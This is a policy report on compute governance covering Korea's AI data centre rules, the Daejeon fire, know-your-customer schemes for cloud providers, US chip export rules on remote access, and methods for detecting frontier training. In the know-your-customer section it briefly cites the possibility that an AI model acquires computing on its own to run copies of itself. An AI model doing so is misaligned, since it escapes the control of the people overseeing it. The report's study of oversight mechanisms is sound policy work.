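To qualify as an AI data centre, a site must have AI accelerators, such as GPUs, with suitable power and cooling. Its designed total power may be at most 1.5 times the power for its computing equipment. According to Park (2026), in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*, it must also meet one of two conditions:

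- its AI racks are designed to receive at least 250 kilowatts, and at least half of the power for all its computing equipment
- its AI racks are designed to receive at least 5 megawatts, whatever their share

Colocation sites qualify even if other companies own the racks. The ministry first proposed thresholds of either 300 kilowatts with a 60 percent share or 10 megawatts. It lowered them after operators asked to include older data centres that convert only some of their space to AI, as Choi (2026) explains in *정부, AIDC 진입 장벽 낮춘다…하위법령 입법예고 앞두고 기준 완화 가닥*.

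The drafters set the threshold in electrical power rather than computing speed because chips are improving so quickly that a few machines might soon meet a speed threshold (Han, 2026, *AI 데이터센터 특별법 하위법령 윤곽…시설 인정 기준은 '전력'*). South Korea's AI Basic Act does use a computing threshold for model developers. Power is easier to check from outside, but a fixed power threshold corresponds to more computing as chips become more efficient.

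The Korean test is more useful than the British and Singaporean ones for finding AI clusters because it counts the power of AI equipment separately. A 20-megawatt site full of bank servers would not qualify, but a site with 5 megawatts of GPUs would. But the test does not distinguish between training models and running finished ones.

The draft also exempts AI data centres outside the Seoul region from the grid assessment if their contracted power is 50 megawatts or less. Based on Choi's figure of about 280 GPUs for 250 kilowatts, each GPU needs roughly 0.9 kilowatts. The ministry expects a site's total power in operation to be up to 1.4 times that of its computing equipment, so a 50-megawatt site could run about 40,000 GPUs. At the chip speed and usage assumed earlier for a 100,000-chip cluster, those GPUs could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

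This is more than ten times the training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act. The exemption would remove one of the government's early chances to review sites that could host very large training runs. The 100,000-chip cluster would be too large for the exemption. For the largest projects, the government is planning a fast track that keeps the technical checks on grid stability, according to Han (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] AI 데이터센터 구축 문턱 낮아진다…업계 기대 속 남은 과제는*.

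### What the Special Act asks in return

Operators must notify the science ministry before construction starts, 30 days before operation begins and within 30 days of a relevant change. The construction notice must give a start date within a year, so that companies cannot claim the benefits for projects they never begin. Under plans the drafters presented in September, each site would also keep the same reference number from construction into operation. Companies that expand by adding factory-built modules still want to know how the notice and permit rules will apply to each addition.

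At the September meeting, the drafters planned no fine for failing to notify. Instead, companies that notified would get priority for support. This should work well for operators who want faster permits or an exemption from the grid assessment, but a developer that wanted to keep a cluster private could decline the benefits and stay off the register. To make the register useful for overseeing training, the government would need to penalise companies that fail to notify and ask what the chips are for. It could ask this in the regular industry surveys the Act already requires, though the answers would be hard to verify.

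Chae Hyun-il and nine other legislators from the governing Democratic Party have proposed going further by requiring a local government permit to build or greatly expand a large AI data centre. Local leaders would have to consult the science minister, hear residents and consider the site's disaster management, as Choi (2026) reports in *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?*. Chae's Seoul district has four data centres, and nine more are planned. Cloud companies object that another permit without clear criteria or deadlines would undo the Act's main benefit.

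The bill would let an authority refuse a site on safety grounds, which a system of notices does not allow. But a mayor who can judge noise and fire risk is poorly placed to judge an AI model. The bill also leaves the definition of "large" to a later decree.

### What designation did not achieve at Daejeon

The rules required national critical infrastructure to have redundancy and regular checks, but the National AI Strategy Committee found that no system at Daejeon, or at the agency's other centres, had a live duplicate at a second site that could take over at once. In March 2024, one of the government bodies using the centre asked for a recovery system for a top-grade service. The centre refused the next month, saying it could not build one until the government had settled its policy for that grade. Other bodies arranged what recovery they could afford, without a common standard.

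The batteries were a known danger too. When the centre opened in 2005, it kept them in a separate basement room, but after 2012 it placed them in the computer rooms, and in 2014 it began using lithium batteries. The centre began moving them in 2024, after the Pangyo fire alerted it to the risk. The government had tightened battery rules for private data centres but had not brought its own centres up to the same standard. In June 2025, 69.5 percent of the sites running the public sector's two highest grades of system still had no separate battery room.

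Responsibility was also divided between the centre, which ran the machines, and the ministries, which ran their own services. No body was in charge of the risk as a whole. Users of the centre said they could hardly claim compensation even when its mistakes caused an outage. A private provider would at least risk losing customers after such an outage.

Designation may still be useful despite this record, since the centre had begun to fix the battery problem and the fire started during that work. Better handling of the batteries might have prevented the fire, and a live duplicate of the centre's systems would have limited the harm whatever the cause. But designation had not produced a deadline for separating the batteries or a budget for duplicates, and no outside authority had forced the centre to act. A government that designated an AI cluster to secure its model weights could make the same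 mistake of relying on designation alone, especially if it owned the cluster or was eager for it to succeed.

The reforms since the fire are more specific. Since February 2026, public data centres have had to separate batteries from computing equipment with fire-resistant walls. The National AI Strategy Committee's plan requires organisations with recovery systems to test them in realistic drills at least once a year. It cites the example of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state company that practises by cutting the power to its own headquarters without warning. The most important systems must recover within an hour, a goal the interior ministry repeated in October (Choi (2026), in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). The government set aside 306 billion won in 2026 to build 134 recovery systems, including 13 live duplicates, and plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030.

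## Can a compute provider be made to know its customers?

Banks have long had to identify their customers, and a government could require the same of compute providers. The United States has gone furthest. In 2024 it proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but has not finalised it. Two export-control rules from 2026 do require some checks. The broader one, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence when a data centre abroad uses advanced American chips to supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Neither rule requires providers to assess how dangerous a customer's model might be, and a developer from the United States or Europe has little to prove beyond where it is based.

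### How banks do it

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify a customer's identity before serving them. In American banking, these rules come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, which the USA PATRIOT Act strengthened in 2001. A bank must identify each customer, find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer and assess the risk of crime. It must also monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury unit that could not examine every payment itself.

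*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Egan and Heim, was the first full design for a similar scheme in AI computing. It warns of problems that arose in banking. Regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some customers also avoided the requirement that banks report transactions above $10,000 in a day by splitting their money across several days or accounts. This is called structuring, and it is now a crime. An AI developer could do something similar by dividing a large order among several providers.

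### The steps for a cloud customer

Suppose a company that a provider has never dealt with wants to rent 10,000 AI chips. Under Egan and Heim's design, the provider would take these steps:

1. Identify the company by collecting its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors.
2. Verify these details against government registers at home and abroad.
3. Find the real owners. A "beneficial owner" is a person who exercises substantial control over the company, or who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of it. If a holding company owns 60 percent of the customer, and one person owns half of the holding company, that person has an indirect stake of 30 percent. The provider must record their name, nationality, home address and identity number.
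4. Screen the company and its owners against sanctions lists and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Other warning signs include unexplained funding and an order much larger than the leading models need.
5. Ask what the computing is for and whether the customer will rent it on to others, then watch for use that does not fit the answer.
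6. Keep records of large orders, including those it refuses.
7. Report customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government has defined.
8. Refuse or stop service when the rules or the government require it.

A legitimate company can easily supply most of what a know-your-customer check requires, since it has already given similar documents to its bank. The stated purpose is harder to check because the provider does not normally see the customer's code or data.

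Identity checks might also be useful against AI systems themselves. Egan and Heim point out that an AI model might try to acquire computing power on its own, for example to run more copies of itself. A provider that dealt only with verified legal entities would be harder for such a system to use, though the system might still act through a real company.

### Why check only the largest customers?

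Full checks on everyone who rents a server would be expensive, and the paperwork would make the few customers who matter harder to spot. Egan and Heim would therefore require full checks only above a threshold of total compute. In 2023 they suggested starting at roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had used that much at the time.

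Providers bill by the hour, so they can track this total without looking at a customer's work. A common estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the chip speed and usage assumed earlier, one chip performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 14 million chip-hours

A customer with 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 58 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which this customer would reach after 29 and 46 days. If the customer reached the full threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

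In practice the provider would usually know much earlier, because chips are scarce, developers want them in one connected cluster, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally involves a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

The threshold is a rough guide to a model's size. Developers run tests and restart training, so a customer's total use may be two to four times what the final training run needs. Some customers would therefore cross the threshold with a model smaller than GPT-4. It would also catch many more customers now than in 2023, since the 100,000-chip run in the earlier example would use about 17 times as much computing. Egan and Heim wanted officials to review the threshold regularly, lowering it if better methods produced the same capabilities from less computing and raising it if society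 became better at managing the risks.

Any practical threshold would miss some dangerous models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that smaller, specialised models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons and cyberattacks, but would leave those models to other safeguards. Their scheme is meant to find the developers of the most capable general models, so it makes sense to check a few customers thoroughly.

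### The American proposal of 2024

The first American plan for cloud KYC was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to hide their location. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreign parties during a declared emergency. Egan and Heim later suggested building on this order, with light checks for all IaaS customers and full checks above the training threshold.

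President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also told the Commerce Department to require infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training.

The department combined the two instructions in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. The rule would have covered American providers and their foreign resellers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use of U.S. Cloud*. A provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and identify the customer's beneficial owners. It would also have had to report a covered training run within 15 days of learning of it.

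Cloud companies objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would switch to competitors that asked for less information. They also pointed out that criminals can sign up with stolen identities. Privacy advocates objected to the end of anonymous server rental and to the amount of personal data that providers would hold. American customers would have had to identify themselves too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

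These objections are strong for small accounts. A hacker may need one cheap server for a few days, and a dissident may have good reasons to rent one anonymously. The objections are much weaker for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars, negotiates a contract and has to show that it can pay.

The department took comments until 29 April 2024 but has not issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the proposal as not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to require training reports, but not his own 2021 order. The department could therefore still finish the rules on identifying customers, but for now no provider has to follow them.

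### Customer checks on chips sold to China

Binding customer checks came instead through chip exports, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and less powerful AI chips to China and Macau. BIS used to presume it would refuse a licence, but now decides case by case if the seller meets a list of conditions.

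The rule measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The rule sets two limits for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and a limit on memory speed.

Several of the conditions concern the people who will use the chips remotely. The buyer must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out military, intelligence and other barred users, and the seller must describe those procedures to BIS. The seller must also list the intended remote users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. If the buyer rents out computing, the seller must also verify promises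 that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to a user the application did not name, unless BIS agrees, and that nobody will give barred users remote access to the resulting models.

The promise about model weights goes further than the EU, UK, Singaporean and Korean rules because it continues to apply after training ends. But BIS gets most of this information indirectly, from sellers who ask buyers, who in turn ask their own customers. Many of those customers are in China, where American officials have little access. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what sellers certify, by any method it considers appropriate. A seller who wants more licences has a reason to be careful, but it also wants to make the sale.

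### The rule of 19 November 2026

In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer in Beijing could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that an American company would have needed a licence to ship to China. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes for years.

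BIS has now narrowed the gap. It released the new rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, to stop companies getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term that the US government now uses for AI.)

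The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. The section requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will consider applications case by case.

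A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 chips with a TPP of 16,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). This threshold measures the computing capacity customers can use at one time, while Egan and Heim's measures the total computing a customer has used. A provider can therefore apply the BIS test on the day it signs a contract.

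The rule controls the chips rather than the rental itself, which allowed BIS to keep part of its old position. A rental inside the United States involves no export of chips, and BIS says the rule is for overseas data centres. A Chinese company that rents a cluster in Virginia therefore appears to fall outside section 744.24.

### What a provider has to know

Under American export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. So a data-centre company cannot avoid the licence requirement by not asking customers who owns them. BIS also says that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Together, these requirements amount to a KYC duty for large customers,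 although companies must work out much of the procedure themselves.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. Suppose an American exporter sells chips to a Malaysian data centre that serves only local banks, and a year later the data centre signs a contract with a Chinese AI developer for more than 12,000,000 TPP. The exporter did nothing wrong if it did not know of this at the time of the sale. But the change of use counts as a new transfer, so the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

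BIS also counts "linked data centres" together. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. If an operator supplies a Chinese developer with 7,000,000 TPP in Malaysia and 6,000,000 TPP in Indonesia, neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but together they would exceed it if linked. The word "aggregate" suggests that different customers count together too, so ten Chinese companies using 1,500,000 TPP each would probably put one data centre over the limit.

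This makes it harder to split an order within one company, but operators can split their networks in response. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing that serves customers from the listed countries separate. The rule does not appear to add up what a developer rents from unrelated providers whose data centres are not connected, although training one model across such sites would be difficult.

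### Existing services and exceptions

A data centre that was already supplying these companies with a significant volume of computing before the rule came out has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". Losing its supply could be worse than a fine for a provider that needs new chips every year. But the wording is vague, and Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements are open to challenge. Those companies could reasonably have relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

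The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent a large cluster for its product recommendations without a licence under section 744.24, but the data centre's operator would need a way to tell that the retailer was not also using the cluster to train a general model.

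The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Singapore's own licensing bill contains no customer checks, so a Singaporean GPU rental company may now face closer questions about its customers from the US government than from its own regulator.

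The new rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and placed export controls on some model weights. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered letting BIS control chip rental directly. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main basis of BIS's authority, so that BIS could control a foreign company's remote access to a chip as well as the chip's export. BIS could then act without a shipment or a change of use, and it could write rules for data centres inside the United States.

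The House passed the bill by a wide margin in January 2026, but it had not become law by the start of December. Its best chance of passing this year is probably as part of the annual defence bill. By October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills that would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and members of the committee want them in the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). That package could still limit chip sales without covering remote access.

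The November rule makes the Act less urgent, but a future administration could withdraw the rule, and a company might persuade a court that BIS had stretched a power over goods to cover services. A statute would remove most of that doubt.

### Checks on nationality and ownership

All the customer checks the US has adopted or formally proposed for compute providers come from export control or emergency economic powers. Those powers exist for dealing with foreign parties, so the checks mostly concern where a customer is based and who owns it.

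| Scheme | Customers covered | What it seeks to find out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Anyone above a compute threshold | Identity, owners and stated purpose | Proposal |
| January 2024 rule | Foreign customers of American IaaS providers | Identity, owners and large training runs | Not finalised |
| January 2026 rule | Remote users of certain chips sold to China and Macau | Barred users and links to eight places | In force |
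| November 2026 rule | Users of advanced American chips in data centres abroad | Headquarters and ultimate parent | In force |

Suppose two companies each rent 50,000 chips from the same data centre in Malaysia. One is a Californian start-up training a model that could help people design biological weapons, and the other is a Chinese carmaker training software that parks cars. Section 744.24 requires a licence because of the carmaker, while the start-up only has to show that it is American.

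The rules do take some account of danger. BIS justifies the November rule by citing the risk that advanced models will help foreign governments develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The size threshold and the exception for recommender systems are meant to leave out less worrying uses, and the January rule excludes military users. But none of these provisions requires a developer to test a model or tell anyone what it can do.

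Egan and Heim wanted a scheme that could also enforce safety rules. If the government required security standards or safe development practices, a provider could ask for confirmation that a developer followed them before granting access to a large cluster. Neither export control nor emergency economic powers would authorize such checks on an ordinary contract between an American provider and an American developer, so Congress would probably have to pass a law.

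Even so, the November rule gives providers a reason to build part of the necessary system. To identify customers with Chinese parent companies, a provider has to find out who owns each of its large customers. It could use the same staff and records to answer a regulator's other questions, including which companies have access to enough chips for frontier training.

### Shell companies and resellers

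A Chinese developer could set up a company in Ireland and rent chips through it. The ultimate-parent test covers this if the provider traces the ownership correctly. The provider would find it harder to discover that someone is holding the shares on the developer's behalf, or that an independent company is renting the chips for the developer. Such an arrangement would still need a licence if the volume were large enough, because the November rule covers both direct and indirect access, and computing supplied "to or for" a listed company.

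Banks have been trying for decades to find out who owns shell companies, and FinCEN still struggles with them. Egan and Heim hoped that a rule due to start in January 2024, which required companies registered in the US to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it, so investigators have one less record to check when they suspect that an American shell company is renting chips for someone else.

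Very few customers can pay for frontier training, which in that respect makes it easier to police than money laundering. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could investigate some of these customers directly and make spot checks. They also want providers to compare customer lists, so that a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its order. Competition law may restrict this, although American authorities have accepted that companies can share information about cyber threats. A technique called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

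Resellers create a different problem because the provider's contract may be with another cloud company instead of the developer. The 2024 proposal would have extended customer identification to foreign resellers, and Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone a customer sublets to. In either case, the provider depends on its customer's answers. It can require those answers by contract and cut off a reseller that refuses to give them, but it cannot easily tell when an answer is false.

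### Would customers move abroad?

Egan and Heim accept that if the US acted alone, customers who value privacy might leave for countries with weaker rules. They propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The Task Force publishes lists of countries with poor safeguards and calls on its members to treat customers from those countries with extra caution.

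Export control deals with part of this problem because the American rules apply to the chips wherever they go. Morrison Foerster notes that section 744.24 applies worldwide, even to American chips built into foreign-made machines. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. A developer that wants the best American chips therefore gains little by moving from Singapore to another country. It can still avoid the rules by using chips that American law does not control, including Chinese ones.

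For this reason, among others, Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies. They argued that a ban would push China to develop its own chips faster, and that renting is safer than selling. Once a chip is in China, the US cannot take it back or control how its owner uses it, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut that customer off.

If the US wants to know what Chinese developers are doing, its 2026 policy partly works against that aim. The US would learn more from a cluster they rent in Malaysia from a cooperative operator than from a cluster in Shanghai, but the January rule made it easier to sell H200 chips to buyers in China, and the November rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere. The January rule reduces this effect by limiting a seller's shipments to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped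 to American customers, measured in total processing performance (TPP).

### Who can afford the checks?

KYC can become expensive, as it has in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. A scheme for frontier training would cost far less because it would cover few customers. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 14 million chip-hours in the earlier example would cost the customer $28 million. A thorough check, at an assumed $10,000, would add less than 0.04 percent to that.

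The same check would be absurd for a customer who pays $50 a month for one server. The 2024 proposal would have required less, but it applied to IaaS in general, so a small hosting company would have had to set up an identification programme even if it owned no AI chips. Large cloud companies already have compliance departments that could take on the work.

A GPU rental company with 300 chips of 16,000 TPP each has only 4,800,000 TPP, so it cannot exceed the threshold under section 744.24 unless its site is linked to others. The exporter that sells it chips may still ask questions, because it has to consider where they will end up. An exporter worried about its liability may prefer a large buyer with a compliance department to a small one that cannot document who its customers are.

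## Can a provider tell that a customer is training a frontier model?

A cloud company can easily tell which customers have rented enough chips for a frontier training run. It can also use its billing records to estimate how much computing they did, to within a factor of about three. It is harder to tell whether they were training a model or running finished ones for users. In experiments published in 2026, software distinguished training from other work with 97 to 98 percent accuracy, but the researchers tested it on at most eight chips at a time. No current law requires a provider to make such checks.

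### Four roles for a compute provider

The idea of using providers this way comes mainly from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., March 2024), which assigns compute providers four roles and assesses how feasible each was at the time.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the premises, hardware and network | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced experts |
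| Record keeper | Keep data on customers and the machines they use | High, since providers already do this for billing |
| Verifier | Check a customer's identity and the amount and type of computing | Likely for large jobs, but providers cannot check code or training data without reading them |
| Enforcer | Restrict or cut off access | High for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

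Heim and colleagues expect providers to keep most of their records themselves and disclose them to the government when they detect a violation or receive a legal demand, although a regulator might require a report on every very large training run. After an incident, the records could also help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer.

No government has built a system of this kind, and the American reporting proposal of January 2024 remains unfinished. Researchers have made more progress on the verifier's role by testing ways to measure how much computing a customer used and to recognise what kind of work the customer was running.

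### Estimating the amount of computing

The formula is the one applied earlier to a cluster of 100,000 chips:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds in use

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. A cloud company knows from its billing records how many chips a customer used and for how long, and manufacturers publish the peak speeds.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, equates a server containing eight B200s to about 18 of the older H100 chips, each of which can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. One B200 therefore has a peak speed of about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the customer's total is:

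20,000 × (2.2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The provider's bill does not show the utilisation. It also doesn't show whether the customer used 16-bit numbers or shorter 8-bit ones, which the H100 processes about twice as fast. If the same is true of the B200, the total could be any of these:

| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
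| 40 percent | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 50 percent | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, although the customer pays the same in every case.

Measurements can narrow this range. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute. Where a provider cannot read the counters, Heim and colleagues suggest using power draw instead, although power does not rise in proportion to speed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) would also let a provider assume a standard utilisation. Reports would then be easy to compare, but they would understate how much computing an unusually efficient developer had done.

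Even a perfect count of the operations that chips perform would overstate the size of a training run, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the unique operations that a model requires from the larger number that the hardware performs.

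The estimate is therefore most useful as an upper limit. A customer that rented 200 of the same chips for 90 days could have performed at most about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers. The provider can rule out a frontier training run on those chips without learning anything about the customer's work, and concentrate on the few customers whose limit is high enough for one.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report these totals to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, or to approved auditors, twice a year. The reports would cover large customers in high-risk countries and include billing and utilisation records. Avellar and Grunewald think the system could be running within about a year but rate its effectiveness as only medium. It would also be too slow for a government to intervene, because a 90-day training run could begin and end between two reports.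 To act in time, a regulator would need to hear when a customer reserves the chips. The American rule of November 2026 avoids the problem of utilisation by counting capacity instead of total use.

### Signs of training

A provider can also look for patterns typical of training. For a frontier run, Heim and colleagues expected tens of thousands of connected chips, fairly constant use, little traffic to the internet, and traffic between machines that reflects how the developer has divided the work. A cluster that serves users, by contrast, is constantly exchanging data with the outside world, and its load depends on demand. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies, large and small, and found that they often already collected this kind of data to improve their services.

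Training also makes power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle. In each step, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results. Power use falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second. Serving users does not normally produce such a steady cycle, because their requests arrive at irregular times.

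The rhythm disappears if a meter averages over longer periods. On the hourly scale that grid planners use, training looks like a large and fairly steady industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

### Tests of workload classification

Workload classification is the task of recognising what a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into Nvidia's chips to take nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. A program trained on this data distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1.1 percent of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training. It needed only 30 seconds of readings and also worked on chip models whose data it had never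 seen. However, the largest machines tested had eight chips, while a frontier cluster has tens of thousands.

Someone who controls a machine's software could falsify the readings from its sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped an external probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted these into training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. An inspector using this method would need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site.

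Kimpson and colleagues studied using a single power meter for a whole data centre, which would be much easier to install. In five-minute samples, their method detected at least 96 percent of ordinary training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. All of their data was simulated. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but they designed the simulated serving themselves and have not checked it against real measurements, so a real data centre might produce many more false alarms.

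Detection became less reliable when researchers deliberately disguised the training, falling to between 43 and 87 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases.

Even a small false positive rate matters a lot here because few customers train frontier models. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 large clusters once each, and 20 of them are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the provider would correctly flag about 20 clusters and wrongly flag about 30 (3.06 percent of 980), so most of its alerts would be false.

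Longer observation removes some of these errors. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute sample would mean nearly three false alarms a day at a data centre with no large training run. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a whole day, they got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Longer observation does not help with ordinary work that resembles training the whole time it runs. Evaluating models in large batches, for example, may produce a similar rhythm.

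Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if providers had to report the results to a regulator. They suggest that providers use software to check customers' declared uses of large clusters and follow up on doubtful cases. A false alarm would lead the provider to ask the customer a question, which is tolerable when there are only a few dozen large customers.

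### What makes training harder to recognise

Developers can now spread training over several sites. Parshall describes one approach, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Each site has a smaller cluster, and less data passes between sites than in conventional training. A provider that owns all the sites can combine its records, but separate providers would have to share theirs.

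Heim and colleagues argue that the size of frontier runs makes it harder to avoid reporting by splitting them among providers. If a run is ten times as large as the reporting threshold, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each one's share below it, and few companies can supply that much computing. The argument is weaker for runs only slightly above the threshold, and it will weaken further if more companies build large clusters.

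Training and serving are also becoming more alike. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering users' questions, so for much of the run the cluster may appear to be serving users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and serving may become unreliable as developers put more computing into running and adapting finished models. A lack of outside traffic would still suggest training, because real users send their questions over a network, but a company only testing its own models would have little outside traffic either. None of the three experiments covered a large reinforcement-learning run.

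A customer may also be allowed to do small training runs. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their method would detect these too, and that the rhythm alone does not show how large a run is. The provider would have to combine the rhythm with the estimate of total computing.

Confidential computing is less of an obstacle than its name suggests. It stops the cloud company from reading a customer's code and data while the chips are working on them, but the company can still count chips and hours, and measure power and network traffic. It can't check details such as which data the customer used for training, but cloud companies do not normally look at those.

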